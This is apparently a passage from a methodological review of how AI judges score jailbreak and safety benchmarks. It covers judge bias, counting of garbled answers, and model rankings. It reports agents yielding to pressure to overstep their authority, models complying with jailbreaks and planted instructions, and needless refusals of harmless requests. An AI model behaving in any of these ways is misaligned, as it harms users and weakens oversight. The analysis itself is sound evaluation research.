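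On the mathematics problems, every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse when assessing strong models' answers. Retraining on strong models' answers improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points. The retrained judges were also about as good on weak models' answers as judges trained on them, and sometimes better.

Strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot, which could explain part of the first result. But that can't explain why eight of the nine judges trained on strong models' mathematics answers did better on strong answers than on weak ones. Judges seem to do best on the kind of answer they were trained on, though performance dropped less when judges trained on strong answers were tested on weak ones than in the reverse case.

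If this carries over to safety, an old judge would probably make more mistakes on new models than on old ones. The HarmBench classifier dates from 2024, so it might classify a 2023 chatbot's answers more accurately than a 2026 one's. That would contradict the suspicion that older models are scored less accurately because they write less fluently. With a judge trained on recent answers, the older model could still be at a disadvantage, though probably a smaller one.

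Updating a judge is easier than training a new one. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on weak models' answers and trained them further on strong models' answers. Two of the three then judged strong answers about as well as judges trained only on strong answers. The developer would still have to rescore the old target models, as with new instructions.

Singh and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate on questions they had seen in training, even when the answers were new. This gives some support to MLCommons' argument that its judges have an easier task because they work with a known set of prompts.

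### Judges and their relatives

Similarity between the judge and the target model may also affect the verdict. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus with harmful requests in English and Hausa. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all 1,440 answers, and GPT-4o also judged 150 of them. Both judges rated 40% of Claude's answers safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of answers safe and GPT-4o rated 18% safe.

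Said and Sani attribute the difference to what they call kinship bias, but the evidence is weak. If they divided the 150 answers evenly, 8 percentage points is four answers out of 50. Even if the judges disagreed on only those four, all four would go the same way by chance about one time in eight (p = 0.125). GPT-4o could also have been too strict with Gemini.

The paper compares the Gemini judge with human labels on 270 answers but doesn't report the judge's errors separately for each target model. The judge missed 26 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. Combined with the published precision of 94.4%, these counts imply a sensitivity of about 0.87 and a false-positive rate of about 0.13. The paper's own rates for the two kinds of error, 9.6% and 3.7%, are lower because they divide the mistakes by all 270 answers. The judge tended to be too lenient. Breaking down the same labels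 by target model would show whether it was especially lenient with Gemini 3 Pro.

This kind of preference would matter most in comparisons between companies. If a developer uses its own judge to compare its own releases, the judge might favour them all equally, and much of the bias would then cancel. But if the preference came from a familiar writing style, the release whose style was closest to the judge's would gain the most.

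### Direction and size

Judges probably make somewhat more mistakes on smaller models' answers, at least when the answers come from attacks and have already fooled another judge. The only support for this is an audit of four models, which found a slight difference. For older models, the best evidence comes from mathematics and general-knowledge questions. It suggests that the judge's age relative to the target model matters more than the target model's own age.

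The direction of the bias is unknown. Most models give few unsafe answers when they aren't under attack. If both of a judge's error rates rose equally, the extra false positives would therefore outnumber the extra misses, and a clumsy model would look less safe than it is. But a judge that discounts vague or unconvincing text could miss so many clumsy harmful answers that the model would look safer instead.

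If a judge's accuracy differs by a few points between models, a model's score would usually shift by a few points. That could reverse a close comparison, but Zhang moved one model's score by 24 points by changing the judge's instructions. Using differently worded judge instructions for a small and a large model is therefore a bigger problem than fluency. These estimates could change once someone measures how judges handle the garbled answers that the audit left out.

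To settle this, people would need to label answers from small and large models of the same family, and from successive releases, without knowing which model wrote them. The sample would need to include answers that judges had rated safe. Labellers would need to rate fluency separately from harm, so that researchers could compare clumsy and fluent answers with the same content. About 250 truly unsafe answers per model would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of around 0.8 to within 5 percentage points, and a similar number of safe answers would give similar precision for the false-positive rate.

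## How unclear answers are counted

Evaluators have to decide how to score answers that are too garbled, vague or off-topic to classify as safe or harmful. Counting them as safe raises a model's safety score and counting them as unsafe lowers it, so the choice matters most when one model gives many more unclear answers than another.

### Where the ambiguity appears

Some judges have a label for unclear answers. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. An answer is invalid if it is irrelevant or does not form a natural sentence, so the label depends on fluency by definition. A judge could call the garbled biscuit answer invalid because of its grammar, even though a thief could use it with some patience.

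An ambiguous answer may get a middling score on a graded scale, and evaluators who want a yes-or-no result must then decide whether to count it as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues counted only StrongREJECT scores above 0.5 as successful attacks, so an answer scoring exactly 0.5 counted as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did the opposite, counting a 3 out of 5 as harmful.

Judges may also disagree. A second judge confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels in Mitra's study of Gemma. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to decide which answers needed more checking. Three language models labelled 37,660 answers to Chinese safety prompts, and a fourth reviewed any answer they disagreed on. Human experts then checked 20% of the unanimous verdicts, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the three-way splits. Answers without a stable verdict got the label "disputed".

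Answers can still be ambiguous when there is no such label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes between asking raters for one label and asking them for every label they consider reasonable. A rater might accept both "yes" and "no" for whether the garbled biscuit answer is actionable. If the rater has to choose one, the recorded choice looks the same as a confident verdict.

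Finally, an answer may contain nothing to judge, as with InjecAgent's invalid outputs. Yang and colleagues counted the three empty answers they received as safe, because an empty answer can't help anyone do harm.

### Four treatments

Let $S$, $U$ and $X$ be the numbers of safe, unsafe and unclear answers. Evaluators can do four things with the unclear ones:

| Treatment | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|
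| Count them as safe | $U/(S+U+X)$ |
| Count them as unsafe | $(U+X)/(S+U+X)$ |
| Drop them | $U/(S+U)$ |
| Report them separately | $U/(S+U+X)$, with the unclear share $X/(S+U+X)$ beside it |

If the other labels are right, counting every unclear answer as safe gives the lowest possible unsafe rate, and counting every one as unsafe gives the highest. The two rates differ by the share of answers that are unclear. Dropping the unclear answers gives a rate in between, and assumes that they are unsafe as often as the clear ones. If one model's highest possible rate is below another's lowest, the first model has the lower unsafe rate however the unclear answers are counted.

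Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, provide an example with a wide gap between the bounds. They used the benchmark that Deng and colleagues had built, which has 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 both judged the answers of Llama 3 8B. The last three columns give the unsafe rate under each treatment:

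| Language and judge | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid | Invalid as safe | Invalid dropped | Invalid as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, GPT-4o | 305 | 9 | 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| English, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 307 | 8 | 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Swahili, GPT-4o | 88 | 129 | 94 | 41% | 59% | 72% |
| Swahili, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 111 | 133 | 71 | 42% | 55% | 65% |

The model did much worse in Swahili however unclear answers are counted. But the gap between the two languages, by GPT-4o's labels, could be anywhere from 39 to 69 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues divide the unsafe answers by all answers, which gives the lower figure.

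The judges found almost the same number of unsafe Swahili answers. They mostly disagreed about how many of the others were safe and how many were invalid, so their unsafe rates differ by 1 point when invalid answers count as safe and by 7 points when they count as unsafe. They may have disagreed partly because the instructions also called an answer invalid if the model showed it hadn't understood, for example by asking for clarification. One judge could see such a reply as harmless and the other as a failure to answer.

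Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 300 answers, but they report only safe and unsafe verdicts. That check therefore can't show whether people would agree about which answers are invalid.

The Swahili example shows how much the treatment of unclear answers can matter. It compares two languages on the same model, so it doesn't show whether weaker models give more unclear answers.

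Unclear answers can also be rare overall but still matter for some prompts. In the Chinese benchmark, only 1.2% of answers were disputed. Yang and colleagues drop these and get an overall unsafe rate of 19.0%. The rate would be 18.8% if all the disputed answers were counted as safe and 20.0% if all were counted as unsafe. But every disputed answer came from an attacked prompt, and 78% came from two of the 21 attack methods, both of which disguise text. For one of those methods, the unsafe rate could be from 30% to 44%, depending on how the disputed answers are counted.

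### When the treatment changes the order of models

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models of similar size from different developers. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the other two from 2025. The unsafe rates, across all ten languages, are:

| Model | Invalid answers | Invalid as safe | Invalid dropped | Invalid as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 17.9% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
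| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 16.5% |

Llama 2 looks safest in two columns and least safe in the last. Counting all of its invalid answers as unsafe is probably unrealistic, but if only 9% of them were harmful and none of Gemma's were, the two models would tie.

How unclear answers are counted also matters when a developer retrains a model. To try to make several models safer, Zhang and colleagues trained them on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. Before this training, Qwen3 8B gave invalid answers to 87% of the Swahili requests. Afterwards, its invalid rate fell and its unsafe rate rose by about the same amount. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to write more coherent but unsafe text.

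Invalid answers were counted as safe, so the whole increase appeared as a loss of safety. Some of it may only mean that the model could now express answers it had already been attempting. But the training also raised the model's unsafe rate from 2.7% to 4.4% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, so it probably made the model somewhat more willing to give unsafe answers.

The opposite happened with Llama 3 8B. In three of four training runs, its unsafe rate fell from 12.5% to about 12%. The share of safe answers also fell, from 77% to between 71% and 72%, while invalid answers rose from about 10% to about 17%. Judged by the unsafe rate alone, the model seems slightly safer, but the main change was that its answers became harder to understand.

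### Two scoring procedures, two treatments

A scoring procedure can determine how unclear answers are counted without mentioning them. A keyword search for refusals counts every unclear answer as unsafe, because a garbled or irrelevant answer contains no refusal phrase such as an apology. StrongREJECT's instructions tell the judge to treat irrelevant answers as refusals, so those answers count as safe.

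This explains much of why the translation-based attack in the study by Nguyen and colleagues scored 96.0% under the keyword search but 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge, which followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The attack scored 62.7% under the trained classifier.

Thirty-one of Vicuna's 50 answers only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, Vicuna returned a muddled version of the request, apparently treating it as text to translate. If the other two models made the same mistake as often, most of the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% comes from answers that neither refused the request nor carried it out.

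The attack also tried each request in four languages and counted as successful if it worked in any of them. One unclear answer out of four was therefore enough for the keyword search to report a success.

### Coherence filters and the answers that remain

Research on emergent misalignment usually handles incoherent answers with a cut-off. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and Turner and colleagues studied it later that year in models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

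Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used the same scoring method in *An Emergent Mirage*. They asked a model eight harmless questions 50 times each. GPT-4o mini then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains the second condition by noting that gibberish and refusals might also score low on alignment. This is plausible because the alignment instructions describe a perfect answer as helpful, safe and ethical, and gibberish isn't helpful. The coherence instructions cover relevance as well as clarity, so a fluent answer to the wrong question can also fail.

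Evaluators still have to choose what to divide by. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports results for two training datasets, with 1,200 answers for each:

| Dataset | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.5% | 3.9% |

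The paper calculates its rates as a share of coherent answers only. Dividing by all answers instead reduces the gap from 1.4 points to 0.6, because the first dataset left the model incoherent more often.

Dropping incoherent answers creates a further problem, because the remaining answers may not be typical of the model. Let $\alpha$ again be the true unsafe rate, and let $k_u$ and $k_s$ be the shares of unsafe and safe answers that pass the filter. The unsafe rate among the remaining answers is

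$$\frac{\alpha\,k_u}{\alpha\,k_u + (1-\alpha)\,k_s}$$

This equals $\alpha$ only if both kinds of answer pass equally often (or if $\alpha$ is 0 or 1). Here are three invented cases with the same true rate:

| Model | True unsafe rate | Unsafe answers kept | Safe answers kept | Rate after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20% | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Small, garbles harmful answers more | 20% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
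| Small, garbles harmless answers more | 20% | 90% | 50% | 31% |

On prompts that ask for harmful help, the second case seems more likely than the third. A small model can memorize a stock refusal, but a harmful answer is usually longer and gives the model more chances to become incoherent. The filter would then keep most of the small model's refusals and discard many of its failed attempts at harmful answers, making it look safer than a large model that behaves the same way.

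The direction of the bias is harder to predict in tests for emergent misalignment, because the questions are harmless and a safe answer is an ordinary helpful reply. Comparing models across the range of sizes that Turner and colleagues used would require the share of coherent answers for each model, and even that wouldn't show whether the discarded answers were harmful.

In the study by Deng and colleagues, 57% of Vicuna's English answers were unsafe and 5% were invalid. In Bengali, 23% were unsafe, 2% were safe and 75% were invalid. If evaluators count invalid answers as safe, Vicuna looks much safer in Bengali than in English. If they drop invalid answers, its unsafe rate is 60% in English and 93% in Bengali, but the Bengali figure is based on only a quarter of its answers.

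### The "unclear" label in 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) assigned an "unclear" label by hand. They first checked whether the model had refused. If it hadn't, they checked whether the answer was both harmful and on topic, and labeled it "unclear" if it wasn't.

Such an answer could be fluent. In one example, a disguised prompt asked for websites selling unlicensed guns, but the model misread it and listed websites for unlicensed fonts.

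Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and its larger successor GPT-4, each in 30 versions. One version was the plain request, and the others were attacks. Combining the published results for all versions gives:

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear answers to plain requests | 0% | 3.1% |
| Unclear answers to all versions | 28.1% | 7.5% |
| Unsafe rate, unclear counted as safe | 25.5% | 31.4% |
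| Unsafe rate, unclear dropped | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| Unsafe rate, unclear counted as unsafe | 53.6% | 38.9% |

GPT-3.5 looks safer than its successor if unclear answers count as safe, about equally safe if evaluators drop them, and much less safe if they count as unsafe. People labeled the answers, so a better automated judge wouldn't remove the problem.

GPT-3.5's unclear answers seem to come from trouble understanding the prompts rather than trouble writing. Six of the 30 versions, all involving disguised text, produced 68% of its unclear answers. In all six, GPT-3.5 also failed to answer a harmless question about a unicorn, while GPT-4 answered it every time. Without those six versions, the unclear share is 11% for GPT-3.5 and 8% for GPT-4.

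The averages therefore depend heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. The gap in unclear answers would widen if the benchmark had more disguised prompts and disappear if it had only plain requests.

### Do weaker models get more unclear ratings?

They probably do when they struggle to understand the prompt. There is little sign of it for plain requests in English. Deng and colleagues provide the widest comparison, using GPT-4 as the judge and no attack other than the change of language:

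| Model | Invalid answers, English | Invalid answers, average of nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 2.6% |
| SeaLLM-v2 7B | 0% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 22.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.1% | 31.7% |

The two OpenAI generations gave invalid answers at almost the same rate, although their results on disguised prompts differed. The small open models gave far more invalid answers, but size is only one possible reason. The languages a model has learned clearly matter a great deal too. SeaLLM, which was trained for Southeast Asian languages, gave invalid answers to under 2% of requests in Vietnamese and Thai but 64% in Swahili.

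Deng and colleagues found that Llama 2 had the lowest unsafe rate of the open models they tested, but they could not tell whether it was safer or just gave more invalid answers.

There is less evidence on model size within a family. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave invalid answers to about 20% of requests, averaged across languages including English, compared with 17.9% for the 13-billion-parameter version that Zhang and colleagues tested. The difference is small, and the two studies used different judges and slightly different definitions of "invalid".

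Newer models don't always give clearer answers either. Qwen3 8B is a year newer than Llama 3 8B, but it gave invalid answers to 87% of Swahili requests before its extra training, compared with about 30% for Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the Llama 3 figure is from before or after the extra training, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain.

A small model's low harm score may also come from real refusals. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, examined this possibility for Gemma 2B. Depending on the attack, the judge gave 62.9% to 92.4% of the model's answers the lowest score, which the paper treats as a refusal. When an attack succeeded, the model could write structured answers about as specific as those of larger models.

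This suggests that poor writing was not the main reason for Gemma 2B's low harm scores. But the paper infers refusals from the harm score itself. If the judge also gave the lowest score to incoherent or irrelevant answers, as StrongREJECT's instructions would require, some of the answers counted as refusals could have been unclear answers instead.

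## Does scoring change which model looks safer?

Counting unclear answers as unsafe instead of safe reversed the order of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, making GPT-4 look safer. Many changes to a scoring rule affect only the size of the gap between two models, not which one looks safer. Someone choosing between two models mainly needs the order to be right, but a developer claiming a large improvement over its last release needs the gap to be right too.

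### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra calculated the non-refusal rate and the unsafe rate from the same answers, so a simple product links them:

$$\text{unsafe rate} = \text{non-refusal rate} \times \text{share of non-refusals judged harmful}$$

The middle column below comes from dividing Mitra's unsafe rates by the non-refusal rates. The last column is the unsafe rate on HarmBench's 400 standard prompts, without the automated search for attacks.

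| Model | Non-refusal rate | Share of non-refusals judged harmful | Unsafe rate | Unsafe rate, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) | 59.4% | 36% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 45.5% | 42% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 68.7% | 49% | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 33.9% | 36% | 12.3% | 4.6% |

The models rank in the same order under both rules. Gemma 2 looks clearly better than Gemma 1 when non-refusals are counted, with a gap of 13.9 points. The gap falls to 2.3 points when harmful answers are counted, and Mitra can't distinguish the two models (p = 0.80). Gemma 2 refused more often, but a larger share of the answers it did give were harmful.

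The product also shows how close each pair came to reversing order. Gemma 2 would have looked less safe than Gemma 1 if its share of harmful non-refusals had been more than 1.31 times Gemma 1's, but the actual ratio was 1.16. Gemma 4 was not close to looking less safe than Gemma 3, because 99% of its non-refusals would have had to be harmful for the two to tie.

The share in the middle column rises for three generations and then drops back to 36% in the largest and newest model. If fluency were the main influence, the share should have kept rising. The earlier rise could still be partly due to better writing, or Gemma 3 could have been more likely to give harmful answers. Size grew with every generation, so the study can't separate their effects. But if the judge misses harm in clumsy text, it probably underestimated Gemma 1's harm the most, and the true improvement from Gemma 1 to Gemma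 4 would be larger than the published one.

Mitra ran the attack search only three times per model. Every Gemma 3 run had a higher unsafe rate than every Gemma 2 run, but the p-value can't go below 0.10 with so few runs, because two of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three are this extreme. The plain prompts give better evidence of a difference. About 45 of Gemma 3's 400 answers were harmful, compared with about 21 of Gemma 2's, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.002 if each prompt counts as an independent trial).

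The scoring rule can matter more within a single category. The first version of the paper reported a 100% success rate on copyright prompts for every generation because it counted non-refusals as successes. Under the harm rule, the rates range from 15.7% to 34.3%, and Gemma 3, the least safe model overall, has the lowest. The choice of attacks also matters. When Mitra replayed attacks developed against other generations, Gemma 1 gave slightly more harmful answers than Gemma 3.

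### Why the second judge agreed so weakly

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged all the Gemma answers. When Mitra had a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge recheck 52 of them, it confirmed 34 of the 46 harmful labels, but the two judges' kappa was only 0.15. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each judge assigned labels at random but used each label as often as it actually did.

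The low figure partly reflects which answers Mitra chose, since all 52 were top attacks selected for high scores from the smaller judge. In the invented example below, two judges label 200 answers. The second row keeps all 46 answers that the small judge called harmful and only six of the rest:

| Answers | Both say harmful | Only small judge | Only large judge | Both say harmless | Agreement | Kappa |
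|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 142 | 88% | 0.66 |
| 52 chosen for high scores | 34 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 71% | 0.14 |

The selection removed nearly all the answers that both judges label harmless, which are the easy ones to agree on. Both judges label so many of the remaining answers "harmful" that they would agree on 66% of them by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. Kappa could therefore be much higher on a random sample of Mitra's answers, but only such a sample would show whether it is.

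The larger judge confirmed 18 of 21 harmful labels in cybercrime, 6 of 9 in misinformation and 5 of 10 in copyright. Applying each rate to its own category, and the rate for the remaining labels (5 of 6) to the other categories, lowers the four unsafe rates to roughly 17%, 14%, 25% and 7%. Their order does not change, but this correction assumes the small judge was equally precise on every generation.

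### Size within one generation

*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares four sizes of Gemma 3, which avoids mixing size with generation. The unsafe rate was 6.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The published example doesn't fit the explanation that small models look safe because they write badly, although the overall rates do. In that example, the smallest model refuses in clear English, while the largest opens with a disclaimer and then complies in full. This is consistent with what *LJ-Bench* reported about Gemma 2B's refusals.

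The paper gives these rates under only one scoring rule. A keyword search for refusals might well shrink or even reverse the trend, because it could count the larger models' disclaimers as refusals.

### Three OpenAI models with the same total

A total score can also hide changes that its parts reveal. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on 14 scripted conversations with people in distress or looking for companionship. Each model went through each ten-turn conversation five times. A language-model judge then scored the 2,100 answers on six dimensions, from 1 to 10, where higher is better:

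| Dimension | Weight | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detection | 30% | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 20% | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |
| Empathy | 15% | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability | 15% | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 10% | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Boundary safety | 10% | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
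| Weighted total | | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

The three models had similar total safety scores, but the newest was the best at detecting a crisis and the worst at withholding advice that it should have left to professionals.

The weights determine which model comes first. Crisis detection and advice safety together make up 50% of the total. If the other weights stayed the same, GPT-5-mini would lead only while crisis detection had more than about 20 of those 50 percentage points. With 15 for crisis detection and 35 for advice safety, GPT-4o would lead by 9.27 to 9.21. Such small differences mean little statistically, but a league table would still rank the models by them.

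Averaging over a conversation also hides differences. In a scenario about a teenager who self-harms, GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for crisis detection but scored 3.6 in the second and third turns. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

The consistency dimension covers whether a model keeps a stable persona and stays coherent from turn to turn. The three scores are almost identical, which weakly suggests that differences in writing matter less among recent models from a leading company. The evidence is weak because an answer can be coherent with earlier ones and still be clumsy, and scores of 9.7 out of 10 leave little room for a difference to appear. Keeman and Keeman also had no human ratings to compare with the judge's, and their scoring platform belongs to Keido Labs, which the first author founded.

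### Two generations rated by people

People rated every answer in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, so an automated judge's taste in prose can't explain its results. The study put the same 726 prompts to four pairs of older and newer models. These are the attack success rates, with the direction of the change in refusals for comparison:

| Older and newer model | Text-only prompts | Prompts with images | Refusals by the newer model |
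|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 4.3% to 26.2% | 6.7% to 27.4% | Fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | under 3% to about 20% | under 3% to about 19% | Fewer |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 63% to 60% | 72% to 50% | Slightly fewer |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 32% to 33.5% | 36% to 35.4% | More |

The newer GPT and Claude models look less safe than their predecessors whether scored by refusals or by harmful answers. The larger, newer Pixtral model refused slightly less often than the older one but also gave fewer harmful answers, so it looks safer only when scored by harmful answers. Qwen Omni refused more often than its predecessor, but its success rates barely changed.

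The paper reports an overall increase of 8% for GPT, but its own rates imply about 21 percentage points. Human raters may also find fluent harmful text more alarming than clumsy text, and the study didn't rate fluency.

### Averaging four judges

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 1,072 simulated work tasks in which a user pressed the agent to overstep its authority. Each agent did every task twice, once after being told it was trusted and once after a safety warning. Four language models judged whether each agent had behaved unsafely, and the researchers averaged the four judges' rates of unsafe behavior to reduce dependence on any one judge.

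Averaging the earlier formula for a measured rate over several judges gives

$$\bar{m} = \bar{p} + (\bar{s} - \bar{p})\,\alpha$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the judges' average sensitivity and false-positive rate. The panel therefore behaves like one judge with average errors. As with a jury, opposite biases can cancel, but shared ones remain.

Gemini 3 Flash had a much lower average unsafe rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had a lower one than DeepSeek V3.2. Most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85% of runs. Jia and colleagues also scored runs without a judge, counting a run as unsafe if the agent called a tool that the scenario classed as unsafe. This method largely preserved the ranking but narrowed the gaps, because it tended to give the safest agents slightly higher unsafe rates than the judges did and the least safe agents lower ones.

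For a subset of 224 runs per agent, the paper gives exact figures from one of the judges, GPT-5.4. A separate judge rated whether the agent had made progress on its legitimate task:

| Agent | Unsafe rate | Task fully or partly completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.5% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 42.4% |

The newer models were both safer and more useful here. Across all 12 agents, those that completed more tasks tended to have lower unsafe rates (rank correlation −0.85), so agents didn't get good safety scores by being incompetent, as they could in AgentHarm. The Gemini gap is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the DeepSeek gap of 4.9 points (p ≈ 0.3, treating the runs as independent).

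The judges were not fully independent of what they judged. GPT-5.4 also helped write the scenarios and played the user who applied the pressure, and DeepSeek V3.2 was both a judge and one of the agents under test. Two people checked 160 runs and agreed on 128, and GPT-5.4 matched their verdict on 109 of those. That overall figure doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on old and new agents.

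### Where the order reverses

The clearest reversal comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) took one set of outcomes and calculated the attack success rate in five ways:

| Way of counting | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| All runs | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Average over shared task suites | 1.5% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
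| Conditional on usefulness to the user | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
| Worst suite only | 3.8% | 66.7% | 57.1% |

Claude is safest in every row, but Gemini looks safer than GPT-4o mini in the first three rows and less safe in the last two. One of those two takes into account how well the agent served its user, much as StrongREJECT takes into account the quality of an answer. The paper bases its main analysis on only the first two rows and calls the other three disputed, so the reversal depends on accepting a less established way of counting.

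Successive versions of Claude Opus also rank differently when the score penalises needless refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in how dangerous the protein's source is. It reports Youden's J, which here is the share of the riskiest requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Opus 4.7 had a higher refusal rate than Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which makes it look more cautious. But its J was 65% lower, and it was no better at refusing the riskiest requests.

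For example, a model that refuses 90% of risky requests and 10% of harmless ones would have a J of 0.80. A successor that refuses the same share of risky requests but 62% of harmless ones would have a J of 0.28, which is 65% lower. Whether the successor is less safe depends on whether needless refusals count as a safety failure. Weidener and colleagues work for a company in this field and say they have run into such refusals, so they have a stake in the answer.

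In both cases, the second rule measures something different from the first, but changing only the judge can also shift models relative to each other by a large amount. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 5 judge the same 3,534 medical answers for unsafe overconfidence. The unsafe rate under GPT-5.4 nano was 54 points higher than under Sonnet for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 5 points higher for Grok 4.3. The choice of judge therefore changed the gap between Gemini and Grok by about 49 points, enough to reverse most comparisons. Gemini and Grok are both recent models that write fluently, so clumsy writing is an unlikely cause.

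Rankings can also reverse when a model judges its own answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 came third when other companies' models judged it and second when it was the only judge. Each model had only 50 answers, so a few verdicts could account for the difference.

### Close calls and clear leads

Most reversals in the middle of a ranking involve models with nearly equal scores. Zhang compared rankings of six models under 12 sets of judge instructions. The average Kendall's tau between any two rankings was 0.89, which means that, on average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The top and bottom of the ranking did not change.

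*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark with text and images, also found that the most and least vulnerable models stayed the same when the judge changed. On one of its two prompt sets, the average attack success rate for 12 models was 33.1% with GPT-5 nano as the judge and 24.0% with a large Qwen3 model, but the same models ranked first and last under all four ways of using the two judges.

Using a stricter rule for what counts as unsafe can narrow the gap between two models in percentage points while widening it as a ratio. Yang and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 28.4% for Kimi K2.5 and 11.1% for Qwen3.5. When they counted only unsafe answers that were also highly actionable, the rates fell to 18.6% and 4.2%. The difference shrank from 17 points to 14, but the ratio of Kimi's rate to Qwen's rose from 2.6 to 4.4. A claim that one model is "twice as safe" can therefore depend on the scoring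 rule, even if the models' ranking stays the same.

Two studies of both weak and strong models found no sign that changing the judge affects the weak ones more. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well models understand physical risks, three judges scored the same answers from five models. Changing the judge moved the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's score by less than 1 point, compared with up to 1.5 points for much larger models, and only three nearly tied models changed rank. *CESBench* (2026) tested 11 models on cryptographic security and found no trend between a model's score and how far the judge's scores differed from a human rater's. But both benchmarks score understanding or knowledge, so neither shows how judges score a clumsy attempt at a harmful answer.

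When many models are compared, even the top rank can depend on the judge. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) analysed 44 models that two published judges had scored on the same prompts. The judges' full rankings were similar, but they put different models first for safety. The model with the least harm overall also refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

Bhatti and Vaddina warn against drawing strong conclusions from changes in model rankings between attacks, because sampling noise alone produced more such changes than they observed. If two models have true unsafe rates of 20% and 22%, and a perfect judge scores one answer per model to each of 400 prompts, the safer model will still appear less safe about one time in four.

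## How to test for the bias and correct it

To check whether a judge mishandles clumsy writing, evaluators can reword answers and score them again, or have people label a sample of each model's answers. Rewording shows how much of the judge's error comes from fluency. Human labels show how often the judge errs on each model for any reason, and evaluators can use those error rates to correct the scores.

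### The rewriting test

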